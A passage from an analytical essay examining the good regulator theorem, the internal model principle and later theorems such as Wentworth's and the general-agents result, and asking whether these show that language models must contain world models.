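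Wonham offers a partial answer. He argues that error feedback need not be assumed, because it follows if regulation stays perfect under a rich enough range of changes to the parameters of the exosystem and the plant. But this still requires perfect regulation. He adds that the principle crudely represents "only a primitive 'intelligence'" and leaves open the questions of learning and adaptation.

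### The bicycle

The internal model principle has a stricter criterion for what counts as a model than the good regulator theorem does, so if the principle's criterion is too weak, the theorem's is too. Thobani tries to show that the principle's criterion is too weak, using the example of a bicycle with a suspension spring. The exosystem is the terrain under the front wheel, the plant is the frame, and the controller is the spring. The terrain's state is its height, H, and the change in height to the next moment, ΔH. The spring's state is its length and the change in its length. Regulation is perfect when the frame is not moving up or down, which happens exactly when the ground is level.

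The terrain's change in height halves at each step until it falls below 0.1, after which it is zero. From a height of 0 and a first rise of 0.8, the ground climbs to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.55 and stays there. Thobani stipulates that each height compresses the spring to a different length, so each state of the terrain corresponds to one state of the spring. Since the terrain has a rule for its next state, the spring has one as well. That satisfies the criterion, and he argues that the four assumptions also hold. But the spring's length matches the ground because the ground is pushing on it. The spring doesn't use its length to infer the terrain's state, and it can't be run ahead to predict how the terrain will change.

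A defender could object that on level ground the spring's length does not depend on height. The spring carries the weight of the bicycle and rider, which is practically the same on a plateau as in a valley, so its length would be the same at both heights and the mapping would not be injective. Using a spring squeezed between the moving ground and a fixed beam would avoid this problem, because its length would change with the height of the ground.

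One could also object that the spring regulates nothing. The frame stops moving because the ground levels out, and it would reach the same target with a rigid rod in place of the spring. But excluding the spring for this reason requires an extra assumption. *seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, a critique by a researcher who hoped to use the principle to show that optimisers contain world models, points out that the principle's conditions hold even when the controller has no effect on anything.

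The most promising objection concerns error feedback. Thobani takes the error signal to be the change in the force on the spring, which is zero on level ground. But the force itself still acts on the spring, which would lengthen at once if the ground suddenly vanished, so the spring is hardly running by itself. The integrator in the water bath differs because it keeps holding its stored number when the error signal is zero.

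### Running cut off from the surroundings

The repair this suggests is to require that the exosystem not affect the controller at all while regulation is perfect. Philosophers call a model that can run like this decouplable or detachable. Wonham quotes a description of one from Mark Twain, whose teacher on the Mississippi told him to learn the river so well that he could steer "by the shape that's in your head" and ignore the one before his eyes.

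Thobani replies that people who cite these theorems rarely check whether the brain or robot they have in mind is cut off from its surroundings in this way, so the repaired principle might not apply to their cases. Thobani also replies that the repaired criterion still admits things that are plainly not models.

*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* gives the simplest illustration. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, match state for state. Neither receives any input from the other, so smashing the Brighton clock would not affect the one in Aberystwyth. By the principle's criterion, each is nevertheless a model of the other.

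Thobani's example of a rock on a beach shows how widely such matches occur. The waves alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, where no later wave reaches it. If the first wave is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock's radioactivity also works as a clock, because it passes through a series of states and never repeats one. The rock's location therefore shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactivity shows how much time has passed. Together, these are enough to work out whether the current wave is high or low.

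| First wave | Where the rock lies | Wave at even times | Wave at odd times |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Beach | High | Low |
| Low | Seabed | Low | High |

The next step is to divide the rock's states into two groups. One contains every combination of location and clock reading that goes with a high wave, and the other contains every combination that goes with a low wave. The rock then moves between the groups in time with the waves, although nothing has touched it since the first wave. The same construction works for anything that contains a clock and a lasting trace of how the exosystem began, as long as the exosystem follows a fixed rule.

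The grouping is the questionable step. Without it, the rock fails the test, because a high wave occurs with endlessly many clock readings and so does not determine the rock's state. Wonham's theorem starts from a given set of controller states, and an engineer could insist on choosing these for what they do in the controller, before looking at the exosystem. The states in each of the rock's groups have nothing in common except the wave they occur with. An integrator's stored numbers don't need to be grouped this way, since different numbers produce different amounts of heat.

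Anyone with a radiation counter and the table above could use the rock to predict these waves, because the rock's location and whether the time is even or odd together give the answer. Thobani thinks a person could not do this, because they would need an infinitely long list of the states in each group. His point does hold for waves that follow a complicated rule. The rock would then supply only the starting wave and the elapsed time, and a person who could work through the rule step by step from there would already have a model of the waves.

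The rock is a weaker objection to the linear results that engineers use, where the mathematics does not allow arbitrary regrouping. *seven ways to improve the internal model principle* accepts that the linear version may well describe a wide range of useful controllers. It also notes that a deterministic system with no input, whether a clock, a rock or a controller, cannot keep in step with a random one, so any randomness in the waves would soon end the match.

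The ability to run without outside input is therefore not enough to make something a model, and it may not be necessary either. A river pilot who checks his memory of the river's shape against each landmark is still using a model, and the corrections probably improve it. Thobani himself thinks that complete independence is a strong requirement and that a lesser degree might be enough. A controller with error feedback is never completely independent, since it will receive an error signal if it strays.

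### Predictions that an agent can use

Thobani bases his own proposal on the difference between the pilot, who steers by the shape in his head, and the rock, which makes no use of its match to the waves. In a genuine model, an agent uses some variables as predictions about variables in the target system, and the agent's success at a task depends partly on using them. The agent may be the controller itself or a person who consults the model. Thobani thinks mappings between two systems are easy to find and matter only if something can use them.

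Thobani's standard combines prediction and use, the two most demanding of the four senses. The internal model principle's criterion partly meets this standard. It provides information about the exosystem, which anyone who has the mapping can use to make predictions, but it doesn't require the controller to have the mapping. The putter, the spring and the rock all fail Thobani's standard. The integrator is harder to classify. Its stored number amounts to a forecast that the heat loss will continue at 10 watts, and the heater's output depends on that number. If someone changed it to 20, the bath would overheat until the running total came down again. Whether this counts as prediction or just bookkeeping depends on how strictly one defines "prediction", and Thobani offers only an initial suggestion.

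*A tale of two densities* (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, 2019) lists a similar set of conditions, taken from philosophers who believe that the brain contains map-like representations. The internal structure must resemble the structure of the thing represented, the organism must be able to exploit the resemblance, the structure must work offline, and the organism must be able to get things wrong and detect the error. The last condition is a useful addition because it distinguishes a pilot, who can find that the shape in his head has a sandbar in the wrong place, from a rock, which can't be mistaken about a wave.

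No one derives conditions like these from the good regulator theorem or the internal model principle. Thobani ends by calling for a new theorem that would show, under precise assumptions, that an agent needs a genuine model for certain tasks. Virgo and colleagues instead define a model relative to an observer, and under their definition even a doorstop has a trivial model.

### A model in the acting

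Enactivists would reject the demand for representations. They hold that cognition consists more in an organism's active engagement with its surroundings than in forming internal pictures of them. Ramstead and colleagues defend a version of enactivism based on the free-energy principle, according to which living things persist by avoiding surprising sensory states. The theory uses two probability distributions. The generative model, P(o, s), gives the joint probability of observations o and their hidden causes s, which include the organism's own actions. The recognition density, Q(s), is the organism's best guess about the causes of what it senses.

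They argue that the organism's internal states encode the recognition density, but that nothing in the brain encodes the generative model. The organism enacts that model by behaving in ways that keep it in the states it needs to be in. They see the model as a control system that guides action rather than describing the world, and they present this view as a new take on the good regulator theorem.

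They state the theorem more strongly than Conant and Ashby proved it, claiming that one system can control another "if and only if" the first is isomorphic to the relevant properties of the second. The 1970 proof establishes neither direction. Some optimal regulators follow no mapping, and the mapping "always play α" counts as a model of the number game even though a regulator that follows it plays badly.

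Still, the enactivist reading suits the theorem in that Conant and Ashby's model consists entirely of what the regulator does in each state. They make no claim about the regulator's inner workings, so it makes sense to look for the model in behaviour. Thobani replies that anyone who locates the model there needs another way to keep the notion from becoming trivial. His worry finds support in the literature on free energy, where *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* accepts that anything with a Markov blanket, a statistical boundary between its inside and outside, can be described as having an implicit generative model, although it adds that not all such models are equal.

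He also points out that many people believe in internal models because a model lets an organism consider what an action would lead to before taking it. A model that exists only in the organism's actions can't do that. Ramstead and colleagues could reply that the recognition density can, since they grant that internal states resemble the world in a way the organism exploits. Part of the disagreement is then about whether "model" should refer to the recognition density or to the pattern of successful behaviour. But if it refers to the behaviour, "every good regulator has a model" comes close to repeating that a good regulator regulates well.

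*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes two ways of applying the theorem to organisms. One uses the model to describe behaviour, which is possible for nearly anything that behaves in an orderly way. The other makes a claim about how the organism works inside, which needs empirical support. People who say that a language model has a world model are usually making a claim about its internal workings.

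## Putting a language model into the theorem

Step 2 of the argument is that a capable language model is a good regulator, or near enough to one. Checking this requires specifying the regulated system S, the model's actions R and the outcome Z that S and R jointly determine. Conant and Ashby wrote long before language models existed, so the table below is one attempt at these assignments, and a defender of the argument may prefer another. The analysis in this section is original except where a source is named.

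| System | S | R | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model in pretraining | The text so far and the token that follows it | A probability for every possible token | The penalty for the token that follows |
| Chat assistant | The user's situation, including the message | The reply | How well the reply serves the user |
| Agent running a web service | Servers, traffic and faults | Commands | Whether the service answers requests |

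The theorem applies only if the regulator observes S exactly, success means low outcome entropy, and the regulator is optimal and free of unnecessary noise.

### A base model predicting the next word

Suppose a passage reads "She had left the washing out overnight, and in the morning it was". In text like this, the next word is "wet" with probability 0.9 and "dry" with probability 0.1. If a network gives "wet" the probability q and "dry" the rest, its expected penalty, or loss, is

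−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q).

| Probability given to "wet" | Expected loss | Entropy of words drawn from the network's odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.9 | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.677 bits | 0.081 bits |
| 1 | infinite | 0 bits |

The network minimizes its loss by reporting the true odds. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, a short theoretical preprint, states the general result that the lowest possible loss equals the entropy of the next token given the text so far, and that a predictor reaches it by reporting the true probabilities. Here the minimum is 0.469 bits, which no predictor can reduce because the text itself varies.

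Now suppose that Z is the word the network produces. To minimise the entropy of Z, the network should always produce "wet", as in the bottom row. But it then gives "dry" a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite whenever "dry" comes up, which makes the expected loss infinite. The theorem also pools the outcomes from all states, so the minimum requires the same word after every passage, and a network that always produced "wet" would be an optimal regulator.

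A more sensible outcome is whether a guess is right or wrong. Always guessing "wet" is right 90% of the time and always guessing "dry" is right 10%, but both give an outcome entropy of 0.469 bits, so they rank equally by the theorem's standard. A program that drew its guesses at random from the true odds would be right 82% of the time, but its higher entropy of 0.68 bits would rank it below always guessing "dry".

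One reason to choose the penalty itself as the outcome, as in the first table, is that training reduces it. But training reduces the average penalty, and the theorem is about how unpredictable the penalty is. A network that gives each word its true probability has a penalty of 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the tenth time. A network that gives each word a probability of ½ has a penalty of exactly 1 bit every time, so its outcome entropy is zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that gave them all the same probability would have a penalty of 15.6 bits at every position in every text, so it would be optimal in the theorem's sense despite having learned nothing.

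These mismatches arise because prediction is a different task from regulation. Ashby's good water bath keeps its temperature so steady that the temperature record doesn't reveal the day's disturbances. A good predictor's odds, however, should change whenever the text gives reason to expect something different. A network in pretraining also can't alter the text, so it has nothing to hold steady.

The network's input also doesn't include all of S, because S contains the token the network is trying to predict. The theorem compares a regulator with every possible table p(r|s), including one that uses the next token in s to give that token a probability of 1. Compared with that table, even the best possible predictor is not optimal. Leaving the next token out of S solves this problem but creates another, because the text so far and the network's probabilities no longer determine the penalty.

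A defender could define an optimal predictor as one with the lowest expected loss, instead of using entropy. A similar theorem then holds. A predictor that chooses at random between two different reports can always lower its expected loss by giving their average instead. If the true probability of "wet" is 0.9, tossing a coin between 0.85 and 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.492 bits, compared with 0.469 bits for always reporting 0.9. So every optimal predictor follows a mapping from text to odds. This is stronger than the original theorem, which has to allow exceptions for harmless noise. The mapping also can't be constant, as the golf putter's is, because different passages have different odds.

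Most of this conclusion is true of any network, however poor. A language model computes its probabilities from the text by a fixed formula, so apart from rounding errors they are a function of the text even before training, when the model's parameters are still random. Training makes the probabilities more accurate, but knowing that they are a function of the text does not help to show whether accurate probabilities require a world model.

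### A chat assistant answering a user

An assistant is more like a regulator than a base model is, because its replies have effects. Someone who asks about a tight chest may see a doctor or go for a run, depending on the answer.

But the assistant sees only the message, not the situation behind it. "My chest feels tight when I run" could come from someone with asthma or someone with a blocked artery. The assistant gives each reply the same probability in both cases, although the two people need different advice. Harwood's generalisation allows for partial views, but it makes the best action a function of what the regulator observes, which here is the message. A good assistant would ask a question before answering, but the theorem doesn't cover this because each round contains only one action.

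Developers don't aim for low entropy either. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, developers adjust an assistant using people's rankings of its replies, to favour qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Suppose users give one assistant five stars 60% of the time and four stars otherwise, so its ratings have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Any developer would choose it over an assistant that refuses every request and always gets one star, even though the second assistant's ratings have an entropy of 0 bits.

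Assistants are also not optimal. Millière and Buckner report that assistants' success is often brittle, and that a superficial change in the wording of a task can make performance collapse. When an assistant solves a problem in one wording but fails in another, its failed reply is worse than one it could have given.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a program picks each token. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the reply is a function of the conversation. At higher temperatures, the same question gets different replies. A user can often change the temperature without changing any number in the network. If following a mapping made a system a model, an assistant would gain or lose its model when the user switched between zero and a higher temperature. *General agents contain world models* (2025), the source of the result known as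 the general-agents theorem, likewise denies that a deterministic policy is meaningful evidence of a model of the environment.

Much of the randomness is also harmless, like the Coin-tosser's in the three-state example, since two differently worded replies may be equally useful.

### An agent keeping a service running

The theorem best fits a language model used as an agent, such as one that manages servers. The agent's commands change the servers, and its operator wants the outcome to stay the same whatever happens, with the service answering every request.

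Even here, entropy is the wrong standard, because the agent could minimize it by switching the servers off for good. The outcome entropy would then be zero, compared with about 0.011 bits for a service that is up 99.9% of the time.

The agent sees the servers through logs and error messages, which are incomplete and arrive late. A full disk and a crashed database may produce the same message. Much of the agent's work is what Conant and Ashby call error control, which always leaves some variation in the outcome, because the agent learns of a fault only after requests have started to fail. The agent can also use cause control, for example by adding servers before a ticket sale it knows about, but no one can warn it of every fault.

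Another difficulty is that an agent's actions affect later states. If the agent restarts a server at noon, the restart affects what it finds at one o'clock, but in the 1970 proof the probability of each state is fixed, whatever the regulator does. Conant and Ashby say that their general formulation of regulation covers cases that involve memory if the sets are defined suitably. For example, S could be everything that will disturb the service in a month, and R could be all the agent's commands in that month. But the theorem lets an action depend on any part of the state. No real agent would be optimal, because the theorem would compare it with regulators that prepare on Monday for Friday's disk failure, before there is any sign of it.

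Regulating a server well may also take very little knowledge. Suppose a program uses up memory and crashes after thirty hours. A scheduled job that restarts it every night prevents the crash without reading any logs. If that is the only fault, no agent can do better. The engineer who wrote the job needed to understand the fault, but the job only repeats the same restart every night.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, reach a similar conclusion about neural networks in general. They treat the idea of a model as an isomorphism as an important reference point for their definition of a world model, but write that the theorem does not seem "immediately useful or relevant" to neural networks because it relies on premises "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". They don't say which premises. In the three cases above,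 exact observation of the state and exact optimality are the hardest premises to satisfy, while low entropy is easy to achieve in undesirable ways.

### If every condition held

If someone found an assignment of S, R and Z that avoided all these problems, and a language model met every condition of the theorem, the theorem would imply that the model's outputs are a function of the states of S.

A lookup table also satisfies this. For the sentence about the washing, the table needs one row that lists 0.9 for "wet" and 0.1 for "dry". With a row for every passage, it could match the best possible predictor without working anything out. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in 1981. Millière and Buckner discuss it under its usual name, Blockhead. It holds an intelligent conversation by finding the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply.

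Such a table is practical for simple games. Li and colleagues point out that it would be easy to write a program that predicts the board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves. There are at most 362,880 ways to fill the nine squares in order, so the table would fit on a laptop. They think it is unhelpful to say that this program has a model of the game, so they look for world models in a network's internal workings instead of inferring them from its accuracy.

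Such a table has a model only in the sense of dependence, so step 3 would still not follow in its strong sense.

This objection doesn't show that language models are lookup tables. Millière and Buckner argue that the models are not literally Blockheads, because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce text absent from their training data. They also warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a network trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. A training objective determines what a network is rewarded for, and the network may meet it in ways no one specified.

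### Compression

The size of the table gives the defender a much better argument. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ possible passages of 20 tokens, so a complete table would need about 10⁹⁴ rows, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these passages are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly follow at each point, there would be 10²⁰ passages, ten million times the number of tokens in a training set of ten trillion.

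A network therefore constantly has to predict passages that are new to it. If it predicts them well with only billions of adjustable numbers, it can't be using a separate stored answer for each one. It must get many answers from a small store, and the most compact store may have a structure like that of the world the text describes.

For example, suppose a network has to complete directions between any two of the 300 stations on an underground railway. A table would need 89,700 rows, one for each pair of starting point and destination. A map with perhaps 350 links between neighbouring stations, together with a method for finding routes, would give the same answers in far less space. A network that found this solution would contain information about how the stations are connected and use it to produce its answers. It would therefore have a world model in a much stronger sense than dependence.

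Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether a system trained to predict what people write could ever do better than people, he replied that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He granted that prediction is statistics, but argued that to compress the statistics, a system has to understand what in the world produces them. Since much of the text comes from people, he reasoned, a good enough predictor would have to work out their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and might then be able to extrapolate to a person wiser than any who has lived.

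Neither form of the argument needs the good regulator theorem. The theorem places no limit on a regulator's size, and a table with 10⁹⁴ arbitrary rows would count as simple by its standard. The argument from compression, by contrast, depends on a network having too little room for such a table. It also doesn't involve holding an outcome steady or a regulator acting on a system. Someone who accepts it therefore has a reason to expect world models in language models that does not depend on the theorem.

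### Where compression can stop short

The argument has two weak points, how well the network predicts and what else could explain its success. A network too small to store a table must compress, but it can do so without forming a map. For the underground, it could store one route between each station and a central interchange, only 300 routes in all, and join two of them for every journey. These directions would always reach the destination, though some would take a traveller into the centre and back out to get to the next station on the line. If most of the directions in the training text go through the centre, this method predicts them well.

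More training would penalise the shortcut whenever the text gave a direct route. The argument is therefore stronger for a nearly perfect predictor than for a merely good one. How close language models come to perfect prediction on unfamiliar text is an empirical question. Sutskever expressed doubts about this in an interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), where he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

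Good prediction can also come from a compact theory with the wrong structure. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. It predicted the view from Earth accurately but implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Parts of the theory correspond to real motions, but someone who inferred the layout of the solar system from the success of its predictions would have got it badly wrong.

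In *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, Liu (2026) raises a different worry, that a learner with limited capacity will keep whatever is easiest to predict. Liu trained small networks to compress a simulated system and its surroundings into a single number. On average, about half of that number's sensitivity was to the surroundings rather than the system of interest. Liu extends the lesson to language models, but the comparison is weak. Liu's networks had to predict the next value of their own summary, so they could improve their score by summarising something steadier. A language model can't do this, because the text determines what it has to predict. Still, a small language model may well use its limited capacity for grammar and stock phrases first, since these come up in every passage.

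### What a proof would need

A proof that successful prediction requires a world model would need at least four further ingredients.

1. A bound on error: the network's loss on text it has never seen must be within a stated distance of the lowest possible loss.
2. A link from text to world: different states of the world must lead to different text. The washing may be wet because of rain or because of a neighbour's hose, and if this never affects any later word, a perfect predictor need not distinguish the two.
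3. A bound on shortcuts: no network of the given size may be able to reach the required accuracy without computing the state of the world.
4. A definition of what it is for a network to contain that state, strict enough to exclude trivial models. For the stronger senses of "model", the proof would also have to show that the network's outputs depend on it.

The third is the hardest to supply because it is a claim about every possible network of a certain size. Pointing out that a map would be an efficient solution doesn't rule out others.

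For simple artificial sources of text, researchers can say more precisely what a predictor needs to know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote Sutskever's remark and call the intuition behind it "natural, but not formal". Their formal version assumes that the text comes from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a token at each move. An ideal observer can't see which state the machine is in, but can assign a probability to each one and update these probabilities after every token. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

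One of their examples produces a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats this cycle forever. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle. An observer who joins at an unknown point and reads "01" knows that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the cycle's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has even odds of being 0 or 1, but the odds for the digit after that differ. After "01" it will certainly be 0, while after "10" it will be 1 three times out of four.

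A network that carries forward only a running summary of what it has read must distinguish these two cases, or its predictions will go wrong one step later. But most of today's language models are transformers, which can look back at the earlier text at every step. A transformer could treat "01" and "10" alike when predicting the next digit, then consult the text again to predict the one after. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that for some sources there are next-token predictors whose final internal state is not a belief state. Teoh and colleagues give the same explanation: being able to look back at the text removes the pressure to compress it into a summary.

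Shai and colleagues nevertheless found belief states in small transformers they trained on sources of this kind, including distinctions that made no difference to the next token. So the networks learned more than the argument guarantees, at least on these sources. Nobody can make the same comparison for the largest language models, because their source is human writing and nobody can list its hidden states.

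Teoh and colleagues prove a result by adding a condition. The network's internal state must already give the correct odds for the next token, and they also require that the state and that token together determine the next state. The next state then gives the odds for the following token, and so on to the end of the text, so the present state must contain everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee the added condition, so they train networks with an extra penalty to encourage it.

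Hong gives an example of what can happen without the condition. A network's output might use only one part of its internal state, while the other part wanders at random. The network could still predict every next token as well as possible. But if someone ran its internal state forward without new text, as one would run a simulation, the error in the whole state could grow in proportion to the number of steps.

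Even Teoh and colleagues' condition doesn't force a network to compress. An internal state that stored the whole text would satisfy it, since the network could add each new token to the end and work out the odds from the stored text. The theorem requires the state to contain everything relevant to the future but allows it to contain anything else too. To prove that the network has a compact model of the world, one would also have to limit the state's size and show that only such a model would fit.

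## Later theorems that prove more

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the good regulator theorem in 2021, and his main addition was a limit on memory. His regulator works in two stages. It first receives an observation X, which carries information about the system's state S, and stores a record M of X. It then receives a task Y and chooses an action using M and Y but not X. The outcome depends on the action, the state and the task. Wentworth measures success by expected utility, the average value of the outcomes, so a regulator that reliably fails no longer counts as good.

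He assumes that the regulator is optimal, that M contains no more information than optimal performance requires, and that the tasks vary enough. The tasks vary enough if, for any two observations that give different probabilities for the system's states, at least one task has a different best action after each observation. He concludes that two observations leave the same record if and only if they give the same probabilities for the system's states.

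For example, suppose that a system is in state s1 or s2 and that the regulator receives one of two equally likely observations, A or B. The chance of s1 is 0.9 after A and 0.7 after B. The task is to choose between a bet that pays 1 if the state is s1 and a sure payment of 0.5. The bet is worth more than 0.5 after either observation, so the regulator can forget which one it received. But if the sure payment is 0.8, it should bet after A and decline after B. A regulator that remembers the observation can then expect 0.9 after A and 0.8 after B, an average of 0.85, compared with only 0.8 for a regulator that has forgotten, whichever option it takes.

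The proof generalises the example. If two observations give different probabilities, some task requires different actions after them, so an optimal regulator must store different records. If they give the same probabilities, the best action for each task is the same after both, and storing different records would waste memory. Ties between equally good actions complicate the argument, and Wentworth's written proof assumes there are none. The golf putter is no longer a counterexample, because it never faces a task that requires a different angle.

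M is a model in a much stronger sense than a mapping from states to actions, because it keeps everything the observation revealed about the state, and the regulator acts on it. But it need not resemble the system. The regulator could store "red" for a probability of 0.9 and "blue" for 0.7, with a list of what to do for each colour in each task. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that very different systems can lead to the same records, so nobody could recover the probabilities from the records alone, though one could recover them from the records and the regulator's strategy together. Wentworth thought it more promising to study when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of the system. M also describes a state, not a rule for how states change. If S is tomorrow's weather, M amounts to a forecast, but the regulator need not be able to extend it to the day after.

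### Where a language model would have to remember

Applying this result to a language model requires specifying where the memory is. Suppose X is a long document in the prompt and Y is a question that comes after it. A transformer can look back at the document once the question arrives, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must summarise the document beforehand. The memory limit applies when an agent's work outgrows the amount of text it can take in, and the surrounding program replaces the early part with a summary. The agent then has to write down what matters before it knows what it will need. This summary is ordinary text, which anyone can read and check.

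The network's parameters are a better candidate for M, because they are all that the network retains of the training text by the time a user asks a question. Readers of Wentworth's post suggested this application. Wentworth agreed with the outline but warned that matching the theorem's parts to a particular network would take careful work.

Real networks violate two of Wentworth's assumptions. Their parameters are not a minimal record of the training text, since language models can recite some of it word for word, and their performance isn't optimal. The lack of minimality matters little, because Wentworth uses minimality only to show that the record contains nothing extra. A regulator with spare memory must still distinguish between observations that require different actions.

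Falling short of optimality matters more. In the example, forgetting causes a loss of 0.05 whenever the sure payment is 0.8. If that task comes up once in a hundred times and forgetting is harmless in the others, the average loss is 0.0005 per task, and training might never remove a loss that small. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a network to retain the distinctions that often matter to its tasks, but much less reason to expect it to retain the rest.

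### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, without assuming optimality or a limit on memory. They can do this because they let an observer supply the model.

In this set-up, the agent's state x determines its action. The action and the environment's state y determine the environment's next state and a sensor signal, and the signal and x determine the agent's next state. Regulation means that, from some starting point, the agent and environment stay within a set of good states forever. Formally, this requires a non-empty set R of good pairs (x, y) that is forward-closed, meaning that if the current pair is in R, the next one is too.

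An observer can read R as an account of what the agent believes. When the agent is in state x, its "belief" is that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

This function is the belief map, and it is consistent if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. The reasoner starts with the environment states in ψ(x), works out which states could follow from each of them given the agent's action, and discards those that conflict with the sensor signal. The belief attached to the agent's next state must include every remaining state. It may include others, because the definition allows for forgetting. Virgo and colleagues prove that ψ is consistent exactly when R is forward-closed.

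A simple thermostat shows the connection. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below and "warm" at 21 °C or above. The thermostat turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". The good temperatures are 19 to 22 °C, and R contains the four pairs in the first two columns.

| Heater | Temperature | Next temperature | Signal | Heater next |
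|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 19 | 20 | cold | on |
| on | 20 | 21 | warm | off |
| off | 21 | 20 | cold | on |
| off | 22 | 21 | warm | off |

Each row leads to another pair in R, so R is forward-closed. An observer can therefore attribute to the thermostat the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when the heater is on, and at 21 or 22 °C when it is off. If the heater is on and the signal is "cold", a careful reasoner would conclude that the room is now at exactly 20 °C. The belief attributed to the thermostat, 19 or 20 °C, is vaguer but consistent with this.

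The main theorem adds a condition about the agent's goal. An agent is a good regulator with regulating set R if and only if the beliefs derived from R are consistent, at least one agent state has a non-empty belief, and every belief implies that the agent is currently meeting its goal.

Even a doorstop passes this test. It has only one state, so its belief is the whole of R and never changes, however complicated its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and doubt that it is worth taking seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, who eliminates suspects by looking for clues and talking to witnesses. The detective's beliefs change with each discovery, and an interpretation should reflect the detective's knowledge of the case. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, but leave a precise account of this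 for later work.

The theorem covers feedback, limited sensors and organisms that regulate their own bodies, all of which cause problems for the 1970 version. But the observer has to supply the rule by which the environment changes. No part of the thermostat has to represent the fact that a heated room gains a degree per step. The belief map is also the regulating set in another form, so it adds nothing to what the observer already knew about the agent's success. Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer chooses the interpretation, but they hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

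If a language model kept a web service within its limits, an observer could attribute beliefs about the servers to it, but the observer could do the same for a scheduled job that restarts a program that leaks memory every night. The theorem provides no way to distinguish these cases, and it applies only to deterministic systems in which regulation never fails. Virgo and colleagues cite the doorstop to show that their theorem does not require designers to build models, whereas Conant and Ashby thought theirs did.

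### Regulators and short programs

*The Algorithmic Regulator* replaces the observer with a measure of shared information. The algorithmic complexity of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, so a million identical readings have a much lower complexity than a million coin tosses. A regulator counts as good if the record of outcomes has a lower complexity with it than without it. Let Δ be this reduction in bits, and let I be the information that regulator and world share, roughly the number of bits saved by describing them together. The probability of a particular world and regulator, given the record, is at most a constant times 2^(I − Δ) under a prior that favours short programs. If the reduction is 100 bits and the shared information is 20 bits, the bound is that constant times 2⁻⁸⁰.

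The golf putter does not count as a good regulator under this result, because the ball goes in whatever the putter does. But the result makes a regulator that shares little information with its world improbable rather than impossible, and even that depends on the prior. A reliably bad outcome also produces a simple record, so a simple record, like low entropy, does not show that the regulation is good. The result would also be difficult to apply to a language model, because no program can compute algorithmic complexity in general.

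### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

The general-agents theorem comes closest to what people want from the good regulator theorem. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind start from an agent's competence at many goals and reach a conclusion about how the world changes. The environment has a finite number of states, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′|s, a). The agent sees the state exactly and chooses its actions without randomness. A world model is a set of estimates of the transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), with a known limit on their error, that can be used to simulate the environment.

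A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time.

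The proof turns such choices into measurements. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3, and that the gate then closes again. An experimenter who doesn't know this probability gives the agent a goal with two options:

- press a green button, then have the gate open at most k times in ten pulls;
- press a red button, then have the gate open more than k times in ten pulls.

The experimenter only needs to see which button the agent presses. At k = 2, red is better, with a 62% chance of success against 38% for green. At k = 3, green is better, with a 65% chance. An optimal agent therefore switches from red to green at k = 3, which suggests a probability of about 3 in 10. A less competent agent may switch at a nearby value instead. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, because switching anywhere else would mean giving up more than half of the best available chance.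 The experimenter can repeat this procedure for every combination of state, action and result.

If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with ten pulls has depth 21, because each pull adds two sub-goals and the button adds one. For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.42/18), or about 0.15. At depth 101, the limit falls to about 0.07. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which is guaranteed only a tenth of the best possible success rate, meets this lower limit at depth 901.

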